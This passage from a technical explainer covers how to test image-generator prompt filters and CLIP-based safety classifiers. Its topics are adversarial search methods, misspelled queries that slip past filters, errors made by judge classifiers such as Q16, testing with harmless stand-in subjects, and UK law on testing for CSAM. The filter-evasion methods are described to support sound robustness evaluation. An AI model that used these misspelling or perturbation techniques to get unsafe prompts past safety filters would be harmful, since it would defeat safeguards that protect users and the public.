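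The two vision-language models in the table also show that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Under the same limit on changes, InstructBLIP gave 47.2% correct answers against PGD but only 16.3% against DeepFool, so PGD missed damaging alterations. A test that used only PGD would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack nearly threefold, and a better search might lower it below 16.3%.

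Croce and colleagues used three checks to detect weak searches of this kind. They applied these checks to a related test that uses their encoders to pick which of two pictures looks more like a third.

1. They allowed larger and larger alterations until the encoder's accuracy fell to zero. With no real limit, a search could replace the picture altogether, so if errors level off well below 100%, the search is probably stuck.
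2. They let the search run longer, which did not lower accuracy much. If errors keep rising with more steps, the tester has stopped too early.
3. They tried Square Attack, a search that uses only the model's outputs, and it found nothing worse. PGD relies on gradients, which indicate how each small change to the picture would affect the score. Some models give misleading gradients, so a search that follows them fails although damaging changes exist. A search without gradients does better in that case, which exposes the problem.

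The first two checks carry over easily to typed queries. First, the miss rate should approach 100% when the search is allowed enough edits, because it can then turn any query into a different one. Since the query's meaning has changed by that point, this result only tests the search and doesn't measure the filter's quality. Second, trying twice as many edit positions and characters should barely change the miss rate at one or two edits.

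The third check needs a different form, because searches such as LEAF's already work without gradients. For short queries, a tester can try every single-character edit. "Bicycle" has only 383 such variants in lower-case letters, so a computer can find the most damaging one in moments. If the quicker search finds an equally damaging edit for nearly all short queries, its results for longer ones are more believable.

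### Filters that judge other filters

Testing an image generator can produce many thousands of pictures, so researchers often use a classifier to label the unsafe ones. Q16 is a common choice. It compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two learned vectors, one for morally positive and one for morally negative content. Researchers often pair it with NudeNet, because Q16 doesn't cover sexual content, and count a picture as unsafe if either one flags it. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.67 for the pair on the categories it covers.

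Han and Lee had good reason to still use Q16 as a judge in 2026, because it had played no part in training their system. They had trained the system with scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's Moderation API, so it might simply have learned to pass those two detectors. Being independent of the training doesn't make Q16 accurate, however, and it doesn't cover sexual content, which made up about 15% of their unsafe test prompts. Their significance tests also used a score derived from the training detectors, so those tests lack the independence that Q16 was meant to add.

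A judge's errors distort the result in a predictable way. If u is the true share of unsafe pictures, b the judge's miss rate and a its false-alarm rate, the judge reports a share of

(1 − b) · u + a · (1 − u).

Suppose 40% of a generator's pictures are hateful and the judge has Q16's error rates for such pictures, with a miss rate of b = 0.306 and a false-alarm rate of a = 0.166. The judge flags 38% of the pictures, which is close to the true share because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If a new defence halves the true share to 20%, the judge flags 27%.

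Suppose another defence leaves the true share at 40% but changes the style of the pictures, so that the judge misses 60% of the hateful ones. The measured share is then 26%, which makes this defence look slightly better than the one that halved the true share. The oil-painting test suggests that this could happen, since a change of style alone made Q16 recognise fewer unsafe pictures.

A judge built on CLIP is a particularly poor choice for testing a filter built on CLIP, because an alteration that moves a picture's embedding away from the blocked subject may mislead both. The tester would then record an unsafe picture as harmless. Shared errors can also go uncounted when a detector is trained on another detector's scores. Han and Lee measured their small network's misses against the scores of the detectors it had learned from, so an unsafe picture that the network and those detectors all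 overlooked did not count as a miss.

To correct for this, people have to label a random sample of pictures from each system being compared, because a defence can change the judge's error rates. The sample should include pictures that the judge passed. A few hundred labels per system would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the example.

### Testing without the worst material

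Labelling unsafe pictures exposes people to them. For UnsafeBench, two people looked at each of 12,932 pictures, and people would have to look at more to establish a very low miss rate, because that takes a larger sample. Qu and colleagues did all the labelling themselves to spare others the exposure, and they share the pictures only on request and for research. Their ethics review board approved the study and saw no ethical problem as long as the labellers did not see pictures that are illegal to view or own.

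Prompt screening compares text with text, so a tester doesn't have to generate unsafe pictures to measure whether misspelled prompts about violence or adult nudity pass the filter. The tester needs pictures only to check whether the generator would still draw the subject.

A tester can use harmless images in place of prohibited ones to test image search. The tester hides, say, 200 labelled photographs of bicycles in a large collection, searches for them with correct and misspelled queries, and counts how many appear in the results that a moderator would inspect. This shows whether the software works, how much an edit to the query worsens the results, and whether a spelling corrector or a retrained encoder reduces that effect. The MS-COCO retrieval test also used everyday scenes, but without labels for every matching picture.

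A test that uses a harmless substitute, such as bicycles, can't measure the miss rate for an unsafe subject, because people may refer to that subject by slang or coded words that have no counterpart for bicycles. Using several substitutes helps, especially if their names resemble the real terms in length, frequency, and how CLIP's tokenizer splits them. The tester can then repeat the comparison of filters on unsafe but legal subjects, such as the violent pictures in UnsafeBench. If the same filter does best every time, it will probably also do best on subjects that nobody can test. If the ranking changes, results on harmless subjects are a poor guide to results on unsafe ones. For example, an encoder retrained with TeCoA was better than one retrained with FARE at judging which pictures look alike, but it caught fewer unsafe pictures.

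### What the law allows in the United Kingdom

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) poses the hardest problem, because possessing a test set is a crime in many countries. The factsheet on AI-generated CSAM in the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) series confirms that creating, possessing or distributing it is also illegal, so using AI-generated images doesn't avoid the problem in the UK.

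UK law also hindered companies that wanted to check their own image generators. In November 2025, the Home Office explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law prevented companies from testing whether an AI model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or at least put them at significant legal risk. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The government proposed a defence for "authorised testers". According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, these could include technology companies and child safety charities. Lord Hanson of Flint presented the amendments in the House of Lords later that month (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

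The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which covers the testing defence, came into force on 29 June. It allows the Secretary of State to create the defence through regulations, but Parliament must approve a draft first. By early December 2026, no such regulations seem to have appeared. A company that makes illegal pictures during a test can't rely on this defence until the regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that particular tester.

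The UK government expects authorisations to come with technical conditions and possibly fees, and testers who break the conditions may face a fine. Parliament would approve the general rules but not each tester, so that the government could add or remove testers quickly.

The defence covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. Testing an image generator together with its prompt filter and safety checker appears to qualify, since the test shows whether the complete product can still produce prohibited material. Measuring how many existing illegal pictures a detector or a moderator's search misses does not clearly qualify, because the technology under test creates nothing. The section doesn't mention detection, so a developer of detectors would need legal advice before relying on the defence.

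The *Online Safety Act 2023* introduced a separate defence for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to offences involving indecent photographs of children. Companies that sell or run filters can't use it.

Companies may soon need better evidence about these detectors, because Ofcom announced on 16 November 2026 that it would require certain services to use automated tools to find CSAM that is not yet on any list. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, the duties are expected to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* reports that Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act.

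Hash lists can't find unlisted pictures, so these services will need classifiers. Most of them can't lawfully measure how often a classifier misses real child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but they could ask a body with legal permission to hold such material to run the filter and return only the counts. A buyer should ask the vendor which organization ran the test, under what legal permission, and at what threshold. If the vendor tested the filter only on legal pictures, its miss rate for CSAM is an extrapolation.
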